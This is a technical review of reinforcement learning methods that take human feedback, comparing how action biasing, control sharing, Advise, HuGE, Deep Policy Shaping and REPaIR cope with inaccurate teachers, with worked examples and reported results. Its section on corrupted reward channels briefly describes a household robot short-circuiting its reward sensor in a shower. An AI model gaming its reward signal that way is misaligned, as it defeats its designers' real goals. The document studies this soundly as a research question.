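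In 2015 Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed learning a potential from arbitrary advice while the agent learns the task. They claimed that starting the potential at zero would leave the best policy unchanged, but Behboudian and colleagues showed that it can change. The method trains the potential on the advice with its sign reversed. Once the potential has settled, the resulting bonus equals the original advice on average, as in plain reward shaping. The 2015 experiments did not reveal this flaw because they used only good advice. Behboudian and colleagues derived a correction that restored the guarantee, but good advice then no longer sped up learning. They recommend a simpler method, which biases the agent's choices towards the advice at first and shrinks the bias to zero. They report that it speeds up learning when the advice is good and still reaches the best policy when the advice is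 misleading.

### Steering the next move

Knox and Stone had already tested two methods of this kind. Both let feedback affect which action the agent takes and keep it out of the formula that updates the Q-values. In action biasing, the agent chooses

a = argmax [ Q(s, a) + β Ĥ(s, a) ]

where argmax means the action with the highest total. In control sharing, the agent takes the action with the highest Ĥ(s, a) with probability min(β, 1), and otherwise chooses as it normally would. In both, β shrinks by 2 per cent at the end of each attempt. It falls to half its starting value after about 34 attempts and to 13 per cent after 100.

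The slip on square 4 shows how differently they work. Suppose an agent has already learned the true values there, 10 for the push and 8.1 for the pull. With action biasing at β = 2, the pull scores 10.1, so the agent moves back and forth between squares 3 and 4 until a random exploratory push ends the attempt. After three attempts, β has fallen to 1.88 and the pull scores 9.98, so the label no longer changes which move scores highest. An agent that had not yet learned anything would follow the label for longer, until it had learned the push's value through exploration.

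With control sharing, the size of the gap doesn't matter. Knox and Stone started β at 1, so the agent at first always takes the action with the highest Ĥ, and on square 4 it pulls the cup back every time. If it uses its own Q-values on the unlabelled squares, the first attempt would never end. β shrinks only when an attempt ends, so the designer has to cap the length of attempts. After 34 attempts, the label still determines about half of the agent's moves from square 4.

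In both cases the label has no permanent effect. An agent trained by reward shaping learns that the pull is worth 10.5 and must unlearn this as β fades, whereas a Q-learning agent under action biasing never learns that value. The separation between labels and learned values is slightly less complete in Knox and Stone's experiments, because they used SARSA, a relative of Q-learning that values an action by what the agent actually does next. If a bad label makes the agent waste time, SARSA's estimates drop for a while and recover as the bias fades.

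On the underpowered car task, action biasing earned the most reward over 500 attempts, and control sharing came second. Knox and Stone (2012) repeated the comparison in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward* and added a second task, balancing a pole on a moving cart. The same two methods did best on both tasks. Reward shaping, even at its best weight, made no significant difference on the pole task. They found that, in general, a method did better the more directly it affected the choice of action, and worse the more it affected the learning of values.

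These experiments are better evidence about learning speed than about protection from bad teachers. For the car, one model of feedback came from a middling trainer and the other from the best of 19. For the pole, one of the researchers did the training. Both methods, along with others, performed worse than an agent without a teacher when Griffith and colleagues made the labels unreliable.

The starting Q-values also matter. If they are too high, a move's value drops once the agent tries it. Steering the agent towards good moves then lowers the values of those moves, while untried bad moves keep their inflated values. Knox and Stone almost always got better results when they started the values low.

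### Fading out and coming back

A fixed schedule gives late feedback very little weight, however useful it is. Suppose somebody puts a plate in the cup's path before attempt 200, and the teacher praises the first step round it. Her praise has less than 2 per cent of the weight it would have had in the first attempt, although the agent needs it more now.

In their 2012 paper, Knox and Stone tied the weight to recent training instead of to the calendar. The trainer switches training on and off with a button. In the simplest version, each action in each state has a trace e between 0 and 1, and

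β = c × e(s, a)

where c is a constant. The trace rises by 0.2, up to the limit of 1, each time the agent takes that action while training is on. It decays whenever training is off. In the full version similar states share their traces, so training the agent near the mark has little effect on what it does at the other end of the table. A teacher can now return at attempt 200 and have full influence over the moves she trains.

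Knox and Stone tested this with an author as the trainer. Trained agents did better than untrained ones, whether the training came at the start or after 20 to 25 attempts alone. Even the weakest result with training on the pole task was almost twice the untrained agent's reward. But each condition had only three runs, too few for statistical significance.

The trace records how recently somebody trained a move, and a wrong label raises it as much as a right one. For action biasing on the car task, c was 100 and Ĥ usually lay between −2 and 2, so feedback could shift an action's score by up to 200 points in a task where a decent attempt loses about 100 points. During training, the agent largely does what the trainer wants. If a biased teacher never stops training, her influence doesn't fade, and the agent may never return to the policy that the environment reward favours. Under a fixed schedule,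 she would have lost her influence even if she kept training.

### A crowd that chooses where to explore

Torne, Balsells and colleagues (2023), in *Breadcrumbs to the Goal*, keep people even further from the final policy. Their method, Human Guided Exploration or HuGE, is for tasks in which the agent has to reach a given goal state, such as a kitchen with certain doors open. A person sees two states the agent has visited and clicks on the one that looks closer to the goal. From these clicks the agent learns an estimated distance d(s) to the goal for every state. Before each attempt it picks a visited state to return to, with probability proportional to

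exp(−α d(s))

The agent goes to the chosen state and then moves at random for a while, which may take it somewhere new. The number α sets the level of trust in the crowd, and at α = 0 every visited state is equally likely to be chosen.

The agent learns its policy from its own attempts, without using the clicks. It treats the moves that led to any state it reached as a demonstration of how to get there, and imitates them. If someone wrongly clicks on square 1 as closer to the mark than square 4, the agent will waste attempts exploring around square 1. But it will still learn correctly how to reach the squares it visits, including the mark if it ever lands there.

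In their main test with people, Torne and colleagues asked 109 volunteers in 13 countries to guide a simulated robot arm that had to open a sliding cabinet, a microwave and a hinged cabinet in order. The volunteers, who were acquaintances of the team and its collaborators, answered whenever they liked, for about two minutes each, and gave 2,678 labels in total. The arm learned the task, and did better than with labels from a program. It also did better than with four annotators, but those four gave only about 1,670 labels, so the improvement may have come from the extra labels and not the extra people.

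Researchers tested wrong and missing feedback with simulated labels in a four-room building. Random errors in the distances slowed learning, but the agent still reached the goal. In one case the estimates had three peaks, only one of them at the goal, and the agent learned to reach all three. It also succeeded, though more slowly, when the researchers stopped updating the estimates partway through. Because the agent generalises from past clicks, it can keep using them when nobody is available. It needed 40 to 59 per cent fewer labels than a method that sends the agent straight to states a person has picked.

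The paper also compares HuGE with an agent that turns the same kind of comparison into a reward and maximises it. In a block-stacking task, that agent finished 6.5 units from the goal on average, and HuGE finished at 0.0. The learned reward can't explain this gap, because the same reinforcement learning algorithm finished at 6.6 with the reward Torne and colleagues wrote by hand. The four rooms task is a fairer test of the learned reward. There the algorithm got within 0.05 of the goal with the hand-written reward but only within 0.48 with the learned one, while HuGE got within 0.02.

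One annotator gave a real robot about 130 labels as it learned to move socks over 20 hours of training (the appendix gives 30). In another run, the robot learned to draw the letter U with 150 labels in six hours. Both runs started from five imperfect demonstrations.

None of the noise tests included a consistent bias, which would hurt HuGE more than random noise does. If people always put the real frontier 3 units further from the goal than some dead end, the agent would return to the dead end 20 times as often as to the frontier at α = 1, and about 8,000 times as often at α = 3. It would still reach the goal eventually, but a physical robot might wear out first.

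### Fifty dropped cups

The mathematical guarantee for potential-based shaping has the same weakness. According to a University of Queensland textbook, it depends on the agent trying every action in every state infinitely often. Action biasing needs continued exploration for the same reason. If the designer turns exploration off while a wrong label still stops the agent from pushing at square 4, the agent may never find out what the push is worth, even as the label's influence fades.

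With endless exploration, all three agents in the following example end up with the same policy, but two of them drop many cups along the way. Suppose each attempt starts on square 1 and the teacher has mistakenly labelled the pull off the edge "right". Under control sharing that starts at β = 1, the agent drops the cup with probability 1 in the first attempt, 0.98 in the second, 0.98² in the third, and so on. The expected total is 1 / (1 − 0.98) = 50 cups, not counting any dropped in exploration. Under action biasing at β = 2 with a learning rate of 0.5, one fall lowers the pull's estimate from 0 to −5, which outweighs the label, and the agent stops pulling. But at β = 100, even an agent that already knew the true values, −10 for the pull and 7.29 for the push, would drop 87 cups before β had shrunk enough for it to choose the push.

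The designer also needs to have written the right reward. Knox and Stone state that in their methods only the environment reward defines good behaviour. Suppose the cup is full of tea, and the reward counts only whether it reaches the mark. The teacher says "wrong" whenever the arm jerks and spills some. The arm moves gently at first, but as her influence fades it goes back to jerking, because jerking is faster and the reward doesn't account for spills. The method discards her correct labels just as it would discard mistaken ones.

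## Weighting feedback by an assumed accuracy

Action biasing and control sharing reduce a teacher's influence on the same schedule whether the teacher is careful or careless. Griffith and colleagues instead tied the influence to the teacher's accuracy. Their approach, policy shaping, treats each label as evidence about which action is best. Their algorithm, Advise, calculates the strength of that evidence from the teacher's consistency, C, which the designer has to supply in advance.

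### From labels to odds

Suppose the forward push from square 3 has received u "right" labels and v "wrong" ones. If the push is a good move, each "right" had probability C and each "wrong" had probability 1 − C, so the whole record had probability C^u (1 − C)^v. If the push is a bad move, u and v swap places and the record had probability C^v (1 − C)^u. Advise starts from even odds, so by Bayes' rule the probability that the push is good is the first number divided by the sum of the two. Dividing top and bottom by C^v (1 − C)^v leaves

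P(good) = C^Δ / [ C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ ]

where Δ = u − v is the surplus of "right" labels over "wrong" ones. With C = 0.8 and two "right" labels, the probability is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94. One label would give 0.8 and three would give 0.98. Only the surplus counts, so 102 "right" labels and 100 "wrong" ones also give 0.94.

At C = 0.5 the formula gives 0.5 for any surplus, so the agent ignores the teacher. Below 0.5 the formula treats a "right" label as evidence that the move was bad. If C = 0.2, two "right" labels leave the push with a probability of only 0.06 of being good, because this teacher usually praises bad moves. Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, confirmed this in simulation, where teachers with a C of 0.2 and 0.8 were about equally useful to agents that estimated C for themselves.

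### One good action per state

This formula judges each action separately and would allow any number of them to be good. But Griffith and colleagues assumed only one best action per state, which makes praise for one action evidence against all the others. The feedback alone then suggests the policy

π_F(s, a) ∝ C^Δ(s, a) × (1 − C)^(sum of Δ over the other actions)

where ∝ means "in proportion to". Between any two actions, the odds come to C / (1 − C) raised to the difference between their surpluses.

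Assuming that only one move is best makes each label count for more. Pac-Man can move in four directions. At an assumed accuracy of C = 0.8, a single "correct" label for moving up gives that move a weight of 4 and the other three a weight of 1 each, so up gets a probability of 57 per cent. If the agent judged each move separately and then scaled the results to add up to 1, up would get only 35 per cent, because the other three would each keep an even chance of being good.

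If the teacher then praises left too, the probability of up falls from 57 to 40 per cent and that of left rises to 40 per cent. When a reviewer asked about teachers who approve of several actions, Griffith and colleagues replied that praised actions would still become more likely than bad ones, but more slowly. They expected most people to choose one good action far more often than the others.

### Multiplying in the agent's own experience

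The agent also learns from the environment reward, through a variant of Q-learning called Bayesian Q-learning. It keeps a bell curve for each Q-value in place of a single estimate, and the curve narrows as evidence builds up. To choose a move, the agent draws a value from each curve many times and counts how often each action comes out on top. These shares form a policy π_R, which Advise multiplies by the teacher's:

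π(s, a) ∝ π_R(s, a) × π_F(s, a)

Suppose the teacher mistakenly praises the pull back from square 3 twice. At C = 0.8, the two labels favour the pull by 16 to 1, so an agent with no experience pulls 94 per cent of the time. Once its own experience favours the push by 9 to 1, it still pulls 64 per cent of the time. At 99 to 1, it pushes 86 per cent of the time. The mistaken labels don't change the Q-values, and the agent's experience can outweigh them without a schedule for reducing their influence.

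Another reviewer objected that multiplying the policies gives both sources equal weight, even if one is less reliable. Griffith and colleagues answered that an unreliable teacher produces a nearly flat π_F, so multiplying by it changes little. This is correct if both policies accurately reflect their uncertainty, but Bayesian Q-learning tends to become certain too quickly. They therefore added an exploration setting to the agent, in addition to the one number Advise needs for the teacher. They tuned this setting by hand, to 0.5 for Pac-Man and 0.0001 for Frogger.

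Later writers disagree about how to classify Advise. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) groups it with methods that use feedback as the reward. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classes it as guidance that acts on the policy. The second classification fits the formula better, because the labels do not enter the reward or the Q-values.

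### Four teachers, two games

Griffith and colleagues compared Advise with action biasing, control sharing and reward shaping. Their Pac-Man board had 25 squares, two food pellets and one ghost, and their Frogger board had 16 squares, two cars and two water hazards. In both games the agent gained 500 points for a win, and lost 500 for a loss and 1 for each step. In the table, 0 means that an agent collected as much reward over 300 games as one without a teacher, and 1 is apparently the maximum possible.

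| Teacher | Game | Action biasing | Control sharing | Reward shaping | Advise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L = 1.0, C = 1.0 | Pac-Man | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| | Frogger | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| L = 1.0, C = 0.55 | Pac-Man | −0.33 | −2.87 | −0.47 | −0.01 |
| | Frogger | 0.05 | −0.32 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| L = 0.1, C = 1.0 | Pac-Man | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| | Frogger | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
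| L = 0.5, C = 0.8 | Pac-Man | 0.25 | −0.18 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| | Frogger | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.22 |

(This table corrects the swapped values of L and C in the original, which lists −2.87 under L = 0.1, C = 1.0.)

Advise had the best score in six of the eight rows and never fell noticeably below zero. Control sharing did worst because a single label was enough to determine a choice, even at C = 0.55, where nearly half the labels were wrong. In this version, each label raised the influence of feedback on that action by 1, and each time step without a label lowered it by 0.001, so 500 steps after a single label, feedback still determined the choice half the time.

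The comparison favours Advise in one respect. Advise received the correct C for each teacher, while Griffith and colleagues tuned its three rivals by hand for a perfect teacher and kept those settings for the other teachers. They argue that knowing C would not have told them how to set the rivals' weights, but their next experiment shows that it would have helped. In Pac-Man, action biasing with labels worth 1,000 points beat learning alone when L was 0.5 and C was 0.8. With a label on every move and C at 0.55, the same weight did great harm and the best of the three weights they tried was zero, so a designer who knew C could have lowered the weight.

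A test on a larger Frogger board provides better evidence for Advise. The board had 36 squares and four cars, which gave 33,360 states, and the agents played the game 50,000 times. All the settings were carried over from a much smaller game. Advise still sped up learning, because C describes the teacher and doesn't depend on the size of the board. The other three methods made almost no difference, because their influence faded on a schedule tuned for the smaller game.

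### Getting C wrong

Nobody knows a real person's C in advance, so Griffith and colleagues tested how much the assumed value matters. They simulated a teacher who labelled half of all moves and whose true C was 0.8, and had the agent assume a C of 0.55, 0.8 or 1.0. At 0.55 the agent learned about as slowly as it did alone. Each label then multiplies the odds by only 1.22 instead of 4, so the agent needs seven labels to shift the odds as much as one should.

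Agents that assumed C was 1.0 learned slightly faster than agents that used the true value. This is surprising because such an agent treats one more label of one kind than the other as proof. The teacher's mistakes probably did little harm because labels were frequent. If the teacher mistakenly labels the best move "wrong", the agent tries the other moves, collects "wrong" labels on those too, and soon returns to the best one.

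Griffith and colleagues warn that too high an estimate of C can still lead to a bad policy, especially when labels are rare. In their longer paper, they nevertheless recommend the closest overestimate of C, as a reviewer had suggested. In the shorter version, they recommend a value as close to the true one as possible.

In *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025) fixed the teacher's assumed accuracy, C, at 0.8 in a Pac-Man game and varied the true value from 0.8 down to 0.2. The agents did poorly whenever the assumed and true values differed. Yamagata and colleagues also found severe losses when a fifth of all moves were labelled. Overestimating C seems to be safe with a good teacher but harmful with a poor one. If the true C is 0.6, a surplus of two positive labels should make the agent 69 per cent sure that a move is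 right, but an agent that assumes 0.8 is 94 per cent sure. If the true C is 0.4 or 0.2, that agent follows labels it should reverse.

The counts often contain signs that C is wrong, but Advise doesn't use them. A teacher who is right eight times in ten would almost never give the same action 102 "right" labels and 100 "wrong" ones. Advise uses only the difference of two, although such a record should raise doubts about C, and agents can use this kind of evidence to learn whom to trust.

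### Better labels or more labels

Under this formula, a designer who can pay for either a more accurate teacher or one who gives more labels usually does better with the more accurate one. The surplus of correct labels over wrong ones averages 0.6 per label for a teacher with C = 0.8 and 0.1 for a teacher with C = 0.55. Each surplus label from the first teacher also shifts the log-odds about seven times as much, so on average one label from the first teacher is worth about 41 from the second. In the Pac-Man experiments, feedback improved Advise's performance when the teacher labelled a tenth of the moves and was always right, but not when the teacher labelled every move with C = 0.55.

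Cruz, Magg and colleagues (2019), in *Improving interactive reinforcement learning*, found the same when a trained agent advised a learner. A simulated robot had to wipe both halves of a table, moving a cup out of the way. It earned 1 point for finishing and lost 0.01 for each step. Certain mistakes, such as reaching for the cup while holding the sponge, lost it 1 point and ended the attempt. The teacher named the next action instead of judging the last one. With advice on a quarter of the moves (L = 0.25) and C at 0.75, learners did not do significantly better than without a teacher. At C = 0.8 they still performed much like learners without a teacher, while at C = 0.95 they came close to those with perfect advice. Raising L to 1.0 made little difference, and at C = 0.75 the extra advice slightly reduced the reward.

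These learners carried out the advice instead of weighing it as Advise would, so a wrong instruction took effect at once. Suppose a task takes 15 moves and the teacher advises on a quarter of them. At C = 0.8, 54 per cent of attempts contain at least one wrong instruction, compared with 17 per cent at C = 0.95. An agent that added up repeated advice before acting would probably be less sensitive to C.

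Cruz and colleagues also varied obedience, the probability that the learner follows a piece of advice. When C was low, learners that obeyed a quarter of the time did much better than learners that always obeyed. When advice was perfect, obeying a quarter of the time was still enough for a large gain over learning alone. Obedience weights advice more crudely than C does, because the agent ignores good and bad advice equally often, no matter how many times the teacher repeats it.

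### Risk and more than one good route

Most tasks have several good solutions, and a teacher may not care which one the agent finds. In *Policy Shaping in Domains with Multiple Optimal Policies*, Sahni, Harrison and colleagues (2016) asked ten graduate students to judge an agent that crossed two grids. In one grid, the two best routes were equivalent, and no student preferred either. In the other, one of the two best routes ran beside pits. Six students favoured the route away from the pits, mostly because it seemed less dangerous, and four had no preference.

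Sahni and colleagues then tested simulated teachers on the grid with the pits, using policy shaping. Agents learned fastest from teachers who praised only the safe route, where a random exploratory step couldn't drop them into a pit. Even a teacher who praised only the risky route did better than one who praised both. The agents' average reward became statistically indistinguishable from the best possible after 109 games with the risky-route teacher and after 177 with the teacher who praised both. Sahni and colleagues explain that praise for one route reduces exploration, so the agent masters that route before it has learned what to do everywhere else.

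On a larger grid with wide corridors and no pits, the agents learned most slowly from a teacher who commented on only one path. The grid had so many equally good paths that the agents probably spent most of their time on squares where this teacher was silent. The simulated teacher that Cederborg and colleagues used in Pac-Man was also too narrow. Assuming one good action therefore suits a teacher who has settled on a route, but whether she should settle on one depends on the task.

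### When no state comes up twice

Advise keeps a separate count for each action in each state. That works on a board with 25 squares, but the joint angles of a real robot arm vary continuously and almost never repeat exactly, so nearly every count would stay at zero or one. Erskine and colleagues list the amount of feedback Advise needs, even on small boards, among its main limitations.

Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz, in *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, replaced the counts with a neural network that generalises from labelled states to similar ones. In their method, Deep Policy Shaping, the network estimates the probability y that an action is good. For each "right" label, training reduces the loss

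−log [ yC + (1 − y)(1 − C) ]

and for each "wrong" label C and 1 − C swap places. If C is 1, the loss grows without limit as y approaches 0, so the network tries hard to fit every label, including the mistakes. If C is 0.8, the loss never exceeds about 1.6. Suppose the network gives a pull a 5 per cent chance of being good, and the teacher accidentally says "right". The label pulls on the estimate only about an eighth as hard as it would at C = 1, so correct labels from similar states can outweigh it.

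The network could still learn some of the noise, so Wei and colleagues also confine its outputs to a band around 0.5 that narrows during training, then multiply them by the agent's own policy. Advise had no schedule for fading out the feedback's influence, but this method brings one back.

Wei and colleagues tested Deep Policy Shaping on a simulated two-joint arm that had to reach a target. A trained agent supplied the labels for the first 10,000 time steps, and a fixed share of them, chosen at random, were wrong. They compared the method with a deep Q-learning agent that had no teacher, and with DQN-TAMER, which adds a model of human feedback to deep Q-learning but has no setting for C, the assumed accuracy of the feedback. Because tuning with human teachers is too expensive, they averaged results over 100 random choices of learning rate and other settings.

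Deep Policy Shaping received the true C in every test. With every label correct, it collected 16 per cent more reward during training than the agent without a teacher. It collected 4 per cent more with 75 per cent of labels correct and 2 per cent less with 60 per cent correct, but either of these smaller differences could be chance. At 60 per cent, DQN-TAMER collected 6 per cent less than the agent without a teacher, which was a significant difference. But when each method used the best of ten settings, DQN-TAMER beat the agent without a teacher at 60 per cent, while Deep Policy Shaping's smaller lead was not significant. Knowing C seems to help most when the other settings can't be tuned.

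### Three repeats of one mistake

All these calculations treat a teacher's errors as independent, so Advise grows more certain each time the teacher who wants the cup on the coaster repeats her mistake. If the agent assumes C = 0.7 and she says "wrong" to the forward push from square 3 three times, Advise concludes that the push is bad with probability

0.7³ / (0.7³ + 0.3³) = 0.343 / 0.370 = 0.93

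although the second and third labels add no information, and the agent should be no more than 70 per cent sure.

Suppose a teacher has fixed beliefs, of which 80 per cent are right, and gives the opposite label to the one she intends one time in six. Her labels are then correct 70 per cent of the time, so C is again 0.7. After three identical labels, an agent that modelled both sources of error would be 79 per cent sure, and further repeats could never take it past 80 per cent, whereas Advise passes 99.9 per cent after nine identical labels.

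A lower C only delays the problem. At C = 0.55, three repeats make the agent 65 per cent sure of the wrong answer, and ten make it 88 per cent sure. Griffith and colleagues argue that, given enough time, any teacher with L above 0 and C other than 0.5 gives the agent enough information to choose the best policy with certainty, but this holds only if the teacher's errors are independent.

The environment reward offers some protection against mistaken labels. After three of them, the agent's own experience has to favour the push by about 13 to 1 before it pushes half the time. If the labels stop there and the agent keeps exploring, its experience will eventually outweigh the labels. If the teacher keeps giving mistaken labels, the required odds more than double with each one. The agent also pushes less and less often, so it gathers less of the experience that could prove her wrong.

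One reviewer raised the related problem that good trainers are inconsistent on purpose. To teach a rat to pull a chain, a trainer first rewards it for going near the chain, then only for touching it, and finally only for pulling it. Griffith and colleagues replied that such feedback guides exploration, and that once it subsides, the agent's own learning should produce the right behaviour. But Advise never discards a label, so if the trainer stops praising the first step without ever calling it wrong, the surplus of positive labels for that step keeps its full weight. The same reviewer suggested that Advise might cope well with late labels because it allows for inconsistency. It can if the delays vary at random, but not if they always put the label on the same wrong move, since that is another repeated mistake.

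Errors can also spread across states. *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an agent that was given a rule before training to go up whenever it was on a ladder. The rule made learning significantly worse, although it had looked harmless. A teacher who labelled moves by such a rule would make the same mistake on every ladder where the agent needed to go down, and a network like Wei's would extend the mistake to ladders the teacher had never labelled.

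Skilled teachers can have gaps of this kind too. Cruz and colleagues examined three trained agents as possible teachers. The one that received the most reward had practised mainly the shorter of two ways to clean the table, and had never visited some of the states on the longer one. Learners did better with a teacher that had received less reward but knew both ways. If the first teacher's advice were right 70 per cent of the time overall, C = 0.7 would be too low for the short way and far too high for the long one.

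## Learning whom to trust, and where

A teacher who knows one route well and another badly would need two values of C, and the designer is unlikely to know either. Some methods therefore estimate reliability for each teacher or situation while the agent learns. The agent has to compare a teacher's labels with something else, such as the environment reward or another teacher's labels, because one teacher's labels alone are not enough to estimate reliability. The estimate is only as good as the source used for comparison.

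### The best attempt so far

*Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback* (Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz, 2020) presents REPaIR, an algorithm that filters the teacher's labels before they reach the learning algorithm. It uses the environment reward to determine whether to keep, discard or invert each label, separately for each action in each state.

During an attempt, the agent stores each state, action and label. When the attempt ends, it adds up the environment reward for the whole attempt, which is the return. For each combination of state, action and label, it remembers only the best return it has ever seen, R_max. The trust t in a "right" label is

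t = (R_max − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

where "lowest" and "highest" are the extremes among all the stored bests. The trust in a "wrong" label is 1 minus the same fraction. The reasoning is that a move can't be catastrophic if it has been part of a good attempt. REPaIR keeps a label if its trust reaches an upper threshold, inverts it if the trust is at or below a lower one, and otherwise discards it.

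Suppose the stored best returns run from −100 to +100, and the best return for a certain move is +60. A "right" label on that move has a trust of 160/200 = 0.8, and a "wrong" label has a trust of 0.2. For policy shaping, Kessler Faulkner and colleagues set the thresholds at 0.05 and 0.35, so REPaIR keeps the "right" label and discards the "wrong" one. For TAMER-P, their name for control sharing, they set the thresholds at 0.05 and 0.85, so REPaIR discards both. Control sharing therefore receives a "right" label only if the move's best return is at least +70, and a "wrong" label only if it is at most −70. Policy shaping receives a "right" label if the best return is at least −30 and a "wrong" label if it is at most +30, so it accepts either label between −30 and +30.

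### Five levels out of six

In the main test, a simulated agent had to put four objects in one bin and two in another, then declare the task finished. It gained 100 points for finishing correctly, lost 10 for finishing wrongly, and lost 1 for every other action. The simulated teacher was correct in a fixed share of states, chosen at random, so it resembled a person with gaps in her knowledge more than one who makes occasional mistakes.

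Kessler Faulkner and colleagues tested control sharing, action biasing (which they call TAMER-W) and policy shaping at ten trust settings each. They compared these with the same methods plus REPaIR, with the trust setting fixed at 0.8. The table shows how many of the ten settings REPaIR significantly beat, roughly matched or significantly underperformed.

| States with correct labels | Control sharing | Action biasing | Policy shaping |
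|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7 / 1 / 2 | 7 / 1 / 2 | 5 / 1 / 4 |
| 20% | 7 / 1 / 2 | 7 / 2 / 1 | 6 / 4 / 0 |
| 40% | 8 / 2 / 0 | 10 / 0 / 0 | 10 / 0 / 0 |
| 60% | 0 / 6 / 4 | 3 / 3 / 4 | 5 / 2 / 3 |
| 80% | 0 / 6 / 4 | 3 / 4 / 3 | 5 / 3 / 2 |
| 100% | 3 / 2 / 5 | 1 / 3 / 6 | 6 / 1 / 3 |

In summary, the paper reports that REPaIR matched or improved performance at five of the six quality levels (83.33 per cent) with control sharing and with action biasing, and at all six with policy shaping. A level counts if REPaIR matched or beat more than half of the ten settings, so the 60 and 80 per cent levels count for control sharing even though REPaIR beat none of the settings there.

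The comparison suits a designer who knows nothing about the teacher and might pick any of the ten settings. A designer who knew the teacher's quality would usually do better by choosing a setting to match, as the paper acknowledges. The rival methods also had little protection from bad labels, because the influence of feedback shrank by only 0.01 per cent after each attempt, or about 1 per cent over the whole run of 100 attempts. In Knox and Stone's experiments, it shrank by 2 per cent after each attempt.

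REPaIR also coped less well with bad teachers than the table suggests. Although it can invert wrong labels, the paper reports an advantage over learning alone only when at least 60 per cent of states had correct labels, or 80 per cent for control sharing.

In a test on a real robot arm that had to find and grasp a cup, a camera system gave the feedback, approving whenever the gripper moved closer to the cup. In a quarter of the positions, the gripper completely hid the cup from the camera. Over 40 attempts, policy shaping with REPaIR scored 1,788 on average, compared with 1,680 for policy shaping with C = 0.8 and 1,027 with C = 0.2. With only five runs of each, the differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.44). Neither experiment used feedback from people.

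### One good attempt is enough

REPaIR assigns the return of an attempt to every move in it, including the mistakes. In the example of the cup on square 3, reaching the mark earns 10 points, a fall earns −10 and other moves earn nothing. If the arm pulls the cup back once and then pushes it to the mark, the return is 10, the highest possible. If the teacher called that pull "wrong", her label was correct, but REPaIR gives it a trust of 0 and inverts it.

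A penalty for each move only partly fixes this. In the task with the bins, a perfect attempt earns 94 points, and one in which the agent adds a needless object and takes it out again earns 92. Since the stored best scores span more than 100 points, when the teacher correctly calls adding the needless object "wrong", that feedback gets a trust of 0.02 or less. That is below the lower threshold for both policy shaping and control sharing. This may partly explain why REPaIR could do harm when the teacher was perfect.

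A lucky result has the same effect. Suppose a hard shove lands the cup on the mark one time in 20 and sends it off the table otherwise. The shove's average return is −9, but the chance of at least one success in 50 tries is 92 per cent. After the first success, the stored best is 10, and later falls cannot lower it. The simulated task did not test this, because each action always had the same result.

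The opposite mistake usually corrects itself. Early in training, the agent may have made a good push only in attempts that ended with a fall, so REPaIR inverts the teacher's praise for it. If the agent still tries that push, one success raises the stored best return. Using average returns instead of the best would reduce the effect of the lucky shove, but the agent's early failures would then lower the averages for all the good moves it made in those attempts.

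### What labels alone can't settle

REPaIR assumes that the environment reward is correct. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues justify this by citing *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which proves that an agent with only one, possibly faulty, signal has no general way to recover.

In one model, every state has a true reward between 0 and 1, but the agent observes a version that some unknown fault may have altered. For example, a household robot might find that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and gives it the maximum reward. If the robot decides that the shower reward is false and bakes cakes instead, it can't be sure that the reward for baking is true either.

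The proof pairs every possible world with a mirror world, in which a true reward of 0.9 becomes 0.1 and the fault changes so that the agent observes exactly the same things. The agent therefore behaves the same way in both worlds. Over t steps, its true rewards in the two worlds add up to t. So in the worst case, any agent falls short of the best possible result by at least half as much as the worst agent does.

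Suppose one teacher wants the cup on the mark and labels every move correctly, while another wants it on the coaster at the other end of the table and always presses the wrong key. Both give the same labels, so an agent with no other information can't tell a faulty signal from a different goal.

Limiting the number of faults does not necessarily help. Everitt and colleagues also considered worlds in which at most two states have false rewards, many states have high ones, and the agent can go anywhere and stay there. An agent that knows about the faults and reasons about them by Bayes' rule explores, then settles on the state that seems best. But the same observations fit a world in which that state is really the worst and the one that looked worst is really the best. With 100 such states, the agent can lose 0.99 points per step out of a possible 1.

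Everitt and colleagues proved that an agent can learn the true rewards if it can check each state from a place known to be free of faults. A majority vote also works if the agent can observe a state's reward from more than 2q places, of which at most q are faulty. For example, five places are enough if at most two are faulty.

REPaIR assumes the environment reward is correct, so any mistake in that reward distorts how much it trusts the teacher. If the reward ignores spilled tea, the attempts with fast, jerky movements score highest. When the teacher labels those movements "wrong", REPaIR gives her label almost no trust and may turn it into praise.

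### The agent's own experience

Yamagata and colleagues compare teachers with what the agent has learned so far. Suppose the forward push from square 3 has eight "right" labels and two "wrong" ones. If the push is the best move, the teacher has been correct 80 per cent of the time, and if it isn't, 20 per cent. The labels fit both explanations equally well. The agent therefore estimates P, the probability that the push is best, from its own policy and the labels together, and then computes

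C = [P × 8 + (1 − P) × 2] / 10

It puts the new C back into the estimate of P and repeats the two steps until C stops changing. This procedure is called expectation-maximisation.

C starts at 0.5, where labels carry no weight, so the agent's own experience determines whether the estimate rises or falls. If that experience gives the push a probability of 0.6 and the pull 0.4, C rises to 0.56, then to 0.72 and 0.80. If the two probabilities are swapped, C falls to 0.44, 0.28 and 0.20. A slight lean in the agent's experience is therefore enough to make the agent start inverting a good teacher's labels.

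To limit such accidents, the method averages C over many states and actions. It gives more weight to states with many labels and large Q-values, since Q-values start at zero and grow with experience. In Pac-Man, with eight simulated teachers whose C ranged from 0.2 to 0.9, the estimates converged on the true values. Agents learned faster than they did without teachers or when they assumed a C of 0.8 for every teacher. But each simulated teacher made random errors at the same rate in every state. If a teacher were reliable on only one route, averaging would hide their unreliability elsewhere, and Yamagata and colleagues suggest estimating C separately for groups of states.

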